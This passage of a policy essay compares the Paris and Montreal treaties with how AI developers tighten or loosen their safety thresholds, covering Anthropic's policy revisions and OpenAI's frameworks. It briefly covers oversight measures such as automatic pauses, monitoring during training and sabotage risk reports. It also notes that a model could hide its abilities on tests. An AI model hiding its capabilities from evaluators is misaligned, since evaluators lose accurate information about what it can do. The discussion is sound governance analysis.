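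Climate Action Tracker, a research group that has assessed governments' targets since before the Paris Agreement, gives similar current figures in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). Its estimates from late 2015 also let readers compare pledges with policies over the whole period.

| Projected warming by 2100 | Late 2015 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, if countries carry out their pledges | 3–3.5°C | 2.6°C |
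| Climate Action Tracker, if countries meet their pledges | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, under current policies | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |

Both groups have changed their methods since 2015, so small differences in the table mean little, but the 0.9°C drop under current policies is large. According to Climate Action Tracker's figures, governments spent the decade catching up with their first pledges and hardly improved on them. Most of the additional ambition is in distant promises, such as reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 or later. If governments also met the long-term targets they have formally submitted or made binding, warming would reach 2.1°C.

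The latest round of pledges added very little. UNEP's projection of warming under the pledges fell by about 0.3°C between its 2024 and 2025 reports. But a change of method accounted for 0.1°C of that, and the United States' withdrawal from the agreement was about to cancel another 0.1°C, according to the abstract in the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. Climate Action Tracker concludes that overall progress has stalled for five years, with the United States, Canada and New Zealand reversing some of their policies. The ratchet cannot bind a country that leaves the agreement, and it does little to make a country that stays carry out its pledge.

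### How much of the improvement came from the ratchet

Clean energy became much cheaper over the same decade, which would have lowered projected warming even without a treaty. *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?*, a summary of a statistical study that Jitong Jiang and Skylar Shi co-wrote, breaks each country's carbon emissions into three factors:

emissions = population × income per person × carbon intensity

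Climate policy mainly tries to change carbon intensity, the amount of carbon emitted per unit of economic output. Carbon intensity fell by about 3% a year from 2015 to 2024, compared with about 1% a year from 1960 to 2015. The first Paris pledges implied a fall of about 4%. But incomes grew about twice as fast as before, so total emissions still rose by almost 1% a year.

With the new data, the study's projection of warming by 2100 fell from 2.8°C to 2.4°C, and the chance of exceeding 3°C fell from 26% to 9%. The researchers compare the past decade with the earlier trend, so the change reflects everything new since 2015, including cheap solar panels. They do not claim that the Paris Agreement caused the change.

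The OECD tried to isolate the Paris Agreement's effect by asking experts to imagine that governments had never adopted it. It received 70 responses from government experts in 64 countries and 178 from other specialists. Among the government experts, average agreement that cutting emissions was a national priority was 84% for 2024. In the imagined scenario without the treaty, it stayed between 50% and 60% until 2040. Respondents expected technology without policy support to deliver only 12% of the solution.

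The survey is weak evidence about emissions, because people who work on climate policy have reasons to believe that it matters. Still, the survey's most specific finding is less favorable to the Paris Agreement than one might expect. The non-government experts thought the treaty's main contribution between 2015 and 2025 was to keep climate action from losing political attention, rather than to raise ambition. This fits the warming projections, in which policies improved a lot and pledges did not.

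Sources disagree about why projected warming has fallen. WRI, the World Resources Institute, credits the treaty's cycle of pledges. E&E News attributes the falling cost of solar panels and batteries "overwhelmingly" to China, but also quotes the view that national targets and new sources of finance since Paris lowered prices by increasing demand. Both accounts can be true, because Chinese factories needed customers and many of them were in countries with climate targets. *Has the Paris Agreement Shaped Emission Trends?* (2025), a study of 106 middle-income countries, describes the treaty's effect on emissions as uncertain. One can say with confidence only that the cycle of pledges probably helped keep existing policies in place, while cheaper technology made them easier to carry out.

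### The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Governments adopted it two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so the damage had already begun.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s, which would not have been enough to stop ozone-destroying chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. But the treaty required expert panels to review the science and the available technology at least every four years, and it let the parties act quickly on the panels' findings.

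If a chemical is already on the treaty's list, the parties can "adjust" its phase-out schedule at a regular meeting. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed countries voting. Six months after official notice, the decision binds every party without ratification, even those that opposed it. Adding a new chemical is slower because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

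The parties used the procedure almost immediately. In 1990 they decided that developed countries would stop using CFCs altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Countries have now phased out almost 99% of the listed ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

The Montreal Protocol's procedure was better designed than the Paris ratchet, but it also addressed a much easier problem. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter, whereas fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy and almost every business and household uses them. DuPont and its rivals also expected to sell the substitutes, so a faster phase-out could help them. The treaty banned trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so a country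 that stayed out would lose access to most of the market. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for it.

Frontier AI, like the CFC industry, has few producers, but it has no equivalent of the CFC substitutes. A refrigerator works about as well with another coolant, but nobody knows how to build a model that helps defenders find software flaws as well as current models do but is useless to attackers. Safeguards are the closest equivalent, but companies have to pay for them without getting a new product to sell. AI also has no trade ban on developers that stay outside a common rule. A dozen companies could agree on changes quickly, so a Montreal-style procedure might work technically for AI, but the companies would have less reason to vote for stricter rules.

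### One-way rules in AI frameworks

No leading AI developer appears to have promised that its framework can only become stricter. The policies that METR reviewed all allow for updates, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document on Californian and European law, allows them as "our processes and regulatory requirements change". California's law requires large developers to publish and justify significant changes to their frameworks, but does not prevent them from loosening the rules.

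Some frameworks have instead required the company to define the next level of protection before that level is needed. OpenAI's rule that it must halt work on a Critical model until it had specified a standard was one example, and Astra tested it. Anthropic made an earlier and more explicit promise in its first framework, published in September 2023, to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any model that reached ASL-3. The framework described safety levels only up to ASL-3 because Anthropic expected that detailed rules for much more capable models would soon be out of date.

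This was a sensible compromise, because Anthropic would write each set of rules when it knew enough to do so, but before it had a finished model that it might have to withhold. However, Anthropic dropped the promise from the second version of the framework in October 2024. In March 2025, it added a weapons threshold that would call for ASL-4 protections for any model that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state weapons programme. Two months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4.

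Anthropic described a line for ASL-4, at least for weapons, before it released an ASL-3 model. Outsiders can't check whether it did so before training one, as it had originally promised. It had not published a standard for ASL-4 protections as detailed as the one for ASL-3. In February 2026 it rewrote the framework again. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), the new version replaced the earlier commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

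The promise failed as a ratchet because the company that made it could also delete it. By contrast, a party to the Montreal Protocol that wanted to remove an adjustment would have to persuade the other parties or leave the treaty.

### OpenAI's safety-case guidelines

OpenAI tightened some of its practices after the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding. Its September guidelines for safety cases apply whether or not a model has crossed a capability threshold. The company therefore has to make a safety case before it knows how capable the model will become, which avoids some of the delay in measuring capability.

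Bu Shuqing, a journalist at the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"). The developer has to document how it trains the model to behave as intended, isolates it from other systems, and monitors it. Someone from outside the training team then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to a group of senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.

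Some rules continue to apply during training. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if it discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw. After a serious incident, the company must investigate the cause and publish the results.

The automatic pause is probably the most valuable of these rules, because under the new guidelines a run stops if no one acts. With Astra, OpenAI had to decide under pressure what to halt. The individual veto is also a stronger check than the Preparedness Framework's Safety Advisory Group, which the leadership can overrule. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

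### Successive thresholds for the whole industry

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on shared limits to "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than humans. They said the limits should evolve, and developers should have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before going beyond each successive capability threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026).

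*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as writing that the capability limits in OpenAI's proposal "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow. Only the demand for evidence would stay the same. By contrast, the Paris Agreement keeps its temperature goal fixed while countries are supposed to strengthen their pledges, and the Montreal Protocol lowered its limits on CFCs until they reached zero.

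Downes called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because checkpoints do limit developers if someone can refuse to let them through. But the proposal does not yet include what someone would need to refuse them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but that it has not specified the first threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass. The article also suggests that an agreement should name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause.

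OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each actual next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. Calculating perplexity takes little computation and does not require anyone to decide what counts as a "hardened" target. It may also be harder for a model to hide its ability, because testers can calculate the score from the model's probabilities rather than its answers.

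But a developer could produce a much more dangerous model without crossing a perplexity threshold. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, including cyberattacks, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity scores also depend on which text the testers use and how the model divides it into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both.

The main argument for a shared rule is competition. OpenAI says that it accepted a competitive disadvantage when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. Its proposal came within hours of a similar announcement from Anthropic, which delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. A common threshold would let both companies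 slow down without falling behind each other. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as something OpenAI wants developers to agree on, but so far they have not.

### Safeguards that rise and fall

Pranav Mehta, an AI governance researcher, proposes borrowing from bank regulation instead of adopting rules that can only tighten. After the 2008 financial crisis, the international Basel III rules introduced counter-cyclical buffers. Regulators can make banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast and lift the requirement when conditions worsen. Mehta would similarly require stronger safeguards when AI capabilities are advancing quickly and allow some relaxation when progress slows. The plan covers models that companies use internally, which Mehta thinks are the least regulated.

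Three measures would determine how much protection a model needs. The first estimates how much damage it could do if it behaved badly:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1. A model with full freedom to use tools and networks scores close to 1 for autonomy, and one connected to very few systems scores close to 0 for reach. If a company connects a model to twice as many systems, the model's compute at risk and the protection it needs both roughly double, even though the model has not changed.

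Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model fail, giving more weight to independent testers and those with better access. In Mehta's illustrative figures, an hour with full access counts five times as much as an hour with only the public interface. The last measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model with little testing or erratic behaviour would need stronger isolation, more audits or a slower rollout.

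A government body would also track how fast compute at risk is rising across the leading companies and use this to decide whether to tighten requirements for all of them. Mehta makes an exception for when a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold that the rules define in advance. Controls then tighten immediately, without waiting for the industry-wide figures.

Mehta gives two reasons for letting requirements fall as well as rise. Politicians may be more willing to keep a system that visibly relaxes when progress slows, and companies can plan their releases around a fixed threshold more easily than around a moving one. Banks have manipulated their own risk estimates, and the Basel rules now limit how far a bank's own calculations can reduce its measured risk below the result of the standard formula. Mehta wants similar standard tables for AI, so that companies can't choose their own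 scores.

The comparison with banking is weakest as an argument for relaxing the rules. When lending slows, some of the risk that the buffer covers goes away or turns into losses that the buffer can absorb. But existing AI models remain as dangerous as before when progress slows, so a Critical model still needs as much security even if its successor is late. Mehta's basic requirements would remain in force, which partly reduces this problem, but the case for relaxing anything beyond them is mostly political.

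The autonomy and reach scores are also relative to the industry's most advanced systems. If every company gave its models more freedom, their autonomy scores could stay the same. This is the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about with moving baselines. Mehta acknowledges that nobody yet has the data to calculate these measures across companies, and that the proposal could create false assurance.

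### Whether a one-way rule backfires

A government or company that knows it can never loosen a rule has a reason to start with a weak one. It may also get stuck with a rule that turns out to be mistaken. Both worries are reasonable, and the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol provide some evidence on each.

Some countries did make easy pledges under Paris. India promised in 2015 that 40% of its electricity capacity would come from non-fossil sources by 2030, and it reached that level in 2021. Climate Action Tracker uses projected emissions instead of the official target when a country's target is weaker than its current policies. Collectively, however, countries reduced their carbon intensity by less than their first pledges implied, so those pledges can't have been too easy overall. There is also little sign that fear of the ratchet made them weak. Paris has no penalty for missing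 a target, so a cautious government had little need to set a low one.

The Montreal parties also started with a weak rule but soon tightened it. Governments in 1987 disagreed about the science and about what industry could manage, and a 50% cut was the most they could accept. The adjustment procedure let them agree to that cut without making it permanent. A weak start is therefore tolerable if tightening is quick and binds everyone. Under Paris, each country decides how much to tighten its own target, and many targets that started weak have stayed weak.

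The parties to the Montreal Protocol made a fairly serious mistake. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties added HFCs to the treaty, through an amendment that countries had to ratify, rather than allowing CFCs again. Where a ban was too strict, they granted narrow exemptions, such as for CFCs in asthma inhalers, until substitutes were ready. So even as the rules kept getting stricter, the parties could correct mistakes by changing what the rules covered and making exceptions, without raising the overall limit.

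An AI company would find it harder than the Montreal parties to tell a correction from a loosening. The parties count tonnes of chemicals, so anyone can see whether a new schedule permits more or less. A safety framework combines descriptions of capabilities, tests, security measures and procedures, and a revision may strengthen some and weaken others. Anthropic's ASL-3 step, for example, added security controls but left out some insiders. A rule against weakening protection would have required someone to decide whether the whole package had become stricter, and under the current frameworks that person would work for the company.

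The timing would also have to be different. Countries revise their Paris pledges every five years, and the Montreal panels report at least every four. At METR's rate, the time horizon of AI models would rise about tenfold even between yearly reviews. An AI ratchet would need to tighten whenever a model crosses a threshold or a serious incident occurs, with scheduled reviews only as a backstop.

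## Moving or dropping the line

No leading AI developer has accepted a rule that thresholds can only be tightened, so each can still loosen or remove its own. Anthropic has left the fullest record of such changes. It has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since 2023, and in February 2026 it dropped the promise the policy was best known for. Governments have also moved thresholds. Climate experts have argued for more than a decade about whether to replace a temperature limit that looks out of reach.

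### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) required stronger protections at each AI Safety Level. If Anthropic's models became more capable faster than it could protect them, the company would "pause the scaling" or delay releasing new ones. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's framework.

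In a footnote to the 2023 text, Anthropic also said it would judge its models' risk without counting the effects of other companies' language models, because a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, describes a narrow exception in that text for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception into a marginal-risk clause.

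| Version | When Anthropic would pause | How rivals' conduct affects this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Its models outgrow the protections it can provide | No effect, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | A model in training is at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, and that security is not in place | Anthropic "might" lower the required safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
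| 3.4, July 2026 | It has a highly capable model, or will soon, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | The duty applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead. If every relevant rival has strong safety measures, Anthropic must match them |

The middle version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to comparing each model in training with the one that had triggered the requirement and, as a last resort, to deleting a model's weights if it could not secure them. The clause about rivals made the promise conditional, but it was in a footnote on the last page of the main text, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting this impression.

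Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It removed the general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and it stopped specifying safety levels beyond the current one. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights had been a requirement for Anthropic, but became a recommendation for the whole industry. The new policy also left out radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as a capability under assessment. Anthropic did not explain these omissions. Within months, its Mythos model was finding thousands of unknown software flaws, and the company restricted access to the model even though the policy had no cyber threshold requiring this.

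Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain at least the ASL-3 level for chemical and biological weapons. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists nonbinding goals on which the company publicly grades itself. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain the company's reasons for going ahead. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances.

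Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Both policies are conditional on paper, but the old one required Anthropic to justify a reduction in public, while the new one doesn't require it to justify leaving safeguards as they are.

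### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the post that introduced version 3. The thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before the trial ended. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty about the risk made it hard to persuade them.

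The second reason was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little ground in Washington. The third was that Anthropic thought it might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. The research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cited, had concluded that its own top security level, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

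Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, also argued that the old version gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because doing so would impose enormous burdens.

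Karnofsky's point is serious for any threshold with a burdensome response. The argument about rivals is weaker as a reason for changing course in 2026, because Anthropic knew about competition in 2023 and decided then that it was no excuse. The company also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The change by 2026 was in its estimate of how burdensome the promise would be and how little help it would get.

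Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options when it could not meet a standard. It could pause and fall behind, though they had never thought a pause was likely. It could keep the promise and then use the exception, which would tempt it to understate its own contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the promise openly, which seemed better to them than the other two.

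But they also list objections, some of them hard to answer. A company that broke an explicit promise to pause would face public outrage and perhaps action from regulators, while one that publishes a report admitting high risk and then goes ahead will probably face much less. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may copy the retreat without copying the new reports. If the problem is that nobody can act alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for laws that bind everyone. It could also have made modest promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing a very capable model.

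Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this retreat in July 2024. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites their prediction that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They thought that investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that reduce their returns, even at a company founded for the sake of safety.

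### When the next threshold arrived

The rewrite soon had practical consequences because of the thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.2 had two such thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and Anthropic then had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. The higher one, "dramatic acceleration" of progress, required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights against states.

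On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but that being confident of this was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a sabotage risk report anyway. Two weeks later, Version 3 of the policy removed the lower threshold.

The remaining threshold is roughly the old higher one. Anthropic counts it as met if AI systems could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the speed of progress. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, measured in effective computing power, then at double speed they improve by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

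Anthropic has revised this definition twice. In April it clarified that it meant the speed of overall progress, not researchers' productivity, which is easier to double. In July it decided the threshold would not be met if progress was steady and AI was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The company said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to define. That explanation is believable, but both revisions rule out readings under which Anthropic would have crossed the line earlier.

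Outsiders soon argued that Anthropic had crossed the line regardless. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public data, agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the review, concluded from its findings that the threshold as Anthropic had written it in July "has already been crossed".

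On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that in the safety document for its newest model, dated 9 November, Anthropic had said that the model had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns the company's direction and the second concerns a single model.

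Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed ASL-4 security before training or deploying a model at this level, unless it used the clause about rivals. Under version 3.4, it plans to fund ambitious security research, log and analyse all its critical AI development, assess its models' alignment, improve its attempts to break its safeguards, and publish risk reports for outside review. These measures are useful, but Anthropic now only recommends protection against theft by states. The duty to delay is also unlikely to apply, because it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

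On 30 November, Anthropic voluntarily delayed its latest model for six weeks and limited employees' use of it, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the filters against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models, and that the delay could grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Yet on the same day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing that the industry should slow down.

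The delay is some evidence against the view that a company will never hold back unless it has promised to. It also weakens the claim that a single developer can't afford to hold back. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. But the delay was only six weeks, and Anthropic was facing growing criticism from safety advocates at the time. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and will decide when the model is ready. No rule in its policy clearly forbade releasing the model on schedule.

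### Clauses about less careful rivals

OpenAI added its own marginal-risk clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area after rigorously confirming that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to prove it.

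The last condition is the most original. Anthropic's old clause had nothing like it, and only required the company to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. But OpenAI only has to stay ahead of the least careful developer, so if that developer weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI can weaken its own as long as they remain stronger. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it still allows the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warned about, because each company can truthfully say that its own release adds little to what is already available.

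GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as companies whose frameworks indicate that they consider comparisons with rivals. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, a condition the model would not meet if a rival's model could already enable one. Neither company sets out conditions as explicit as OpenAI's.

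No developer appears to have openly invoked such a clause. OpenAI would have had to announce it, and instead defended the release of Astra by pointing to its safeguards. That may change, because the first condition is becoming easier to meet. Several developers of capable models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), have no full safety framework. Anthropic no longer needs an exception, because its current policy makes the stronger safeguards depend on rivals from the start. If a decision to go ahead relies partly on a comparison with rivals, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve the risk report.

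### OpenAI and persuasion

A developer can also drop a category of risk. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked four, including persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs or get them to act against their own interests. Under the framework, the company could not release a model that still rated High in any category after safeguards. It rated several models Medium for persuasion, including o1 in 2024. In February 2025, it kept its research agent out of the service other companies build on while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion risk.

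In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks tracked under its safety framework. The revised framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either instantaneous or irreversible. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

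The argument for this is reasonable. A cyberattack can happen within hours of a model's release, so it makes sense to check for that ability beforehand. The damage from persuasion accumulates over many conversations, and a company that monitors its service has time to notice and respond. But OpenAI did not show that its models had become less persuasive or that its other measures worked better than a release threshold would. In a later study in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that additional training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive on political issues. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

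### The July 2026 review

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered these changes for NPR audiences in July 2026. It reported on the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven experts then graded each company in each area against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades.

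Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own when their models approached dangerous levels. Some had made the pledges depend on competitors. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost", a phrase that Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) attributed to the panel.

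The count of four is the reviewers' judgement, not a score on one of the 37 indicators, and it groups quite different changes together. Anthropic deleted an explicit promise, while OpenAI kept a halt clause and added a way to lower its safeguards. The institute also has its own position on pausing, since it organised a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Still, the reviewers had no obvious reason to favour or punish Anthropic in particular, and they ranked it first overall while telling it to reverse its retreat. The absence of the other five companies from the list doesn't count in their favour, because a developer that never promised to pause would not appear on it.

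### Government lines in computing power

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. A lower line of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Crossing either line required only reporting and did not restrict what a company could build.

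President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In a further order three days later, he described existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". He did not argue in either order that large models had turned out to be less dangerous, or that 10²⁶ operations was the wrong threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released the following month, had taken several times that amount of computation. The federal government therefore lost its reporting threshold at about the time companies began to cross it. California has since used the same number to define which models its 2025 AI safety law covers.

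The EU handled changes more carefully. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ line through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period, normally three months. The law lists reasons for changing the line, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. A developer whose model is above the line can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the line as posing one.

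The duties attached to the line took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the law, mainly those on high-risk uses such as hiring, but did not propose moving the line. It does not appear to have moved the line by late 2026, although the largest models had passed it years before.

A future amendment could raise or lower the threshold and still be called an update. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 would then take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, a 27-fold reduction. The Commission should therefore lower the threshold if it is meant to track danger, but raise it as developers build larger models if it is meant to pick out the handful of most advanced ones. The Commission would have to say what the threshold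 is for before anyone could tell whether a change corrected or weakened it.

### Climate proposals for a different target

In October 2014 the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel published a comment in *Nature* titled "Ditch the 2 °C warming goal". They thought the goal was effectively unachievable, let politicians appear to be acting when most were doing little, and did not specify what any government should do. They also doubted that surface temperature was the right measure, because it had barely risen for 16 years while the oceans kept absorbing heat. They wanted to replace the goal with a set of "vital signs" for the planet, including carbon dioxide concentration and ocean heat, along with goals that governments could act on more directly.

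Anthropic's case for version 3 similarly combines the complaints that the threshold is a poor measure and that nobody can meet it, and it also replaces one firm line with several kinds of reporting. The complaint about measurement can be tested, and in the climate case it looked weaker after 2015 and 2016 both set temperature records. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf had already replied to Victor and Kennel that surface temperature matters most for the damage, and that a brief slowdown was no reason to stop using it as the measure. The complaint about feasibility has held up better, since current pledges would still lead to about 2.6°C of warming.

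Governments did the opposite of what Victor and Kennel advised. Fourteen months later, they kept the 2°C goal, worded it more strictly, and added a goal of 1.5°C. They added the lower number because a UN review had found serious risks below 2°C, even though it was clearly harder to reach. In Glasgow in 2021, they put more emphasis on 1.5°C. Governments therefore don't always weaken a target as they gain experience with it.

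Warming is about to exceed 1.5°C, and people are again proposing to replace that limit. Lamboll and Rogelj's fixed estimate of 1.65–1.8°C would give the treaty's other limit, "well below 2°C", a precise meaning, and some people may treat it as the new line. Bill Gates argued in October 2025 that governments should pay less attention to temperature and judge climate policy by how much it improves people's lives. UNEP and many climate scientists would keep 1.5°C as the level to return to after an overshoot.

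Raising the limit from 1.5°C to 1.7°C would delay the next breach by only about seven years at the current warming rate of 0.27°C per decade. Having replaced one limit, governments might then find it easier to replace another. Gates's standard, human welfare, depends on income, health and many other things, so it could improve for years while emissions rose, and no government would ever have to admit to crossing a line. Keeping 1.5°C avoids both problems, although governments would have to take seriously a target they have already missed.

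### How to tell learning from retreat

Four questions help to separate a legitimate reset from a retreat.

The most important question about moving or dropping a threshold is whether the evidence about risk changed or only the cost of complying. The UN's review of the 2°C limit presented evidence of harm, and governments tightened the goal. Trump's orders mentioned only the burden on companies. A change in cost can be a good reason to alter how a developer reduces a risk, but it isn't evidence of how much risk is tolerable.

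It also matters whether the change came before a model crossed the threshold. A developer that revises a threshold when no model is near it does not know whom the change will favour. But a company can know that its models are approaching a threshold long before the public does, so timing is less conclusive than it looks. One should ask how close the models were both when the company began the revision and when it published the result.

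It also matters who approved the change. Nearly all the world's governments adopted the Paris goal, including those with the most to lose from warming. In company frameworks, the people who approve a looser rule are usually the ones who benefit from it. Finally, the old line should remain visible. If UNEP had published the emissions gap only for its new pathway, readers would not have known that the gap was larger under the old one. A developer that thinks its old threshold was mistaken should still be willing to say whether its models have crossed it.

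Anthropic's version 3 does poorly on the first question. Its point about ambiguity is a valid lesson, but the evidence on biological risk had become more worrying, since the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. These would justify a better-defined threshold or more caution, but they don't explain why Anthropic had to drop its promise to pause. Its other reasons concern cost and rivals.

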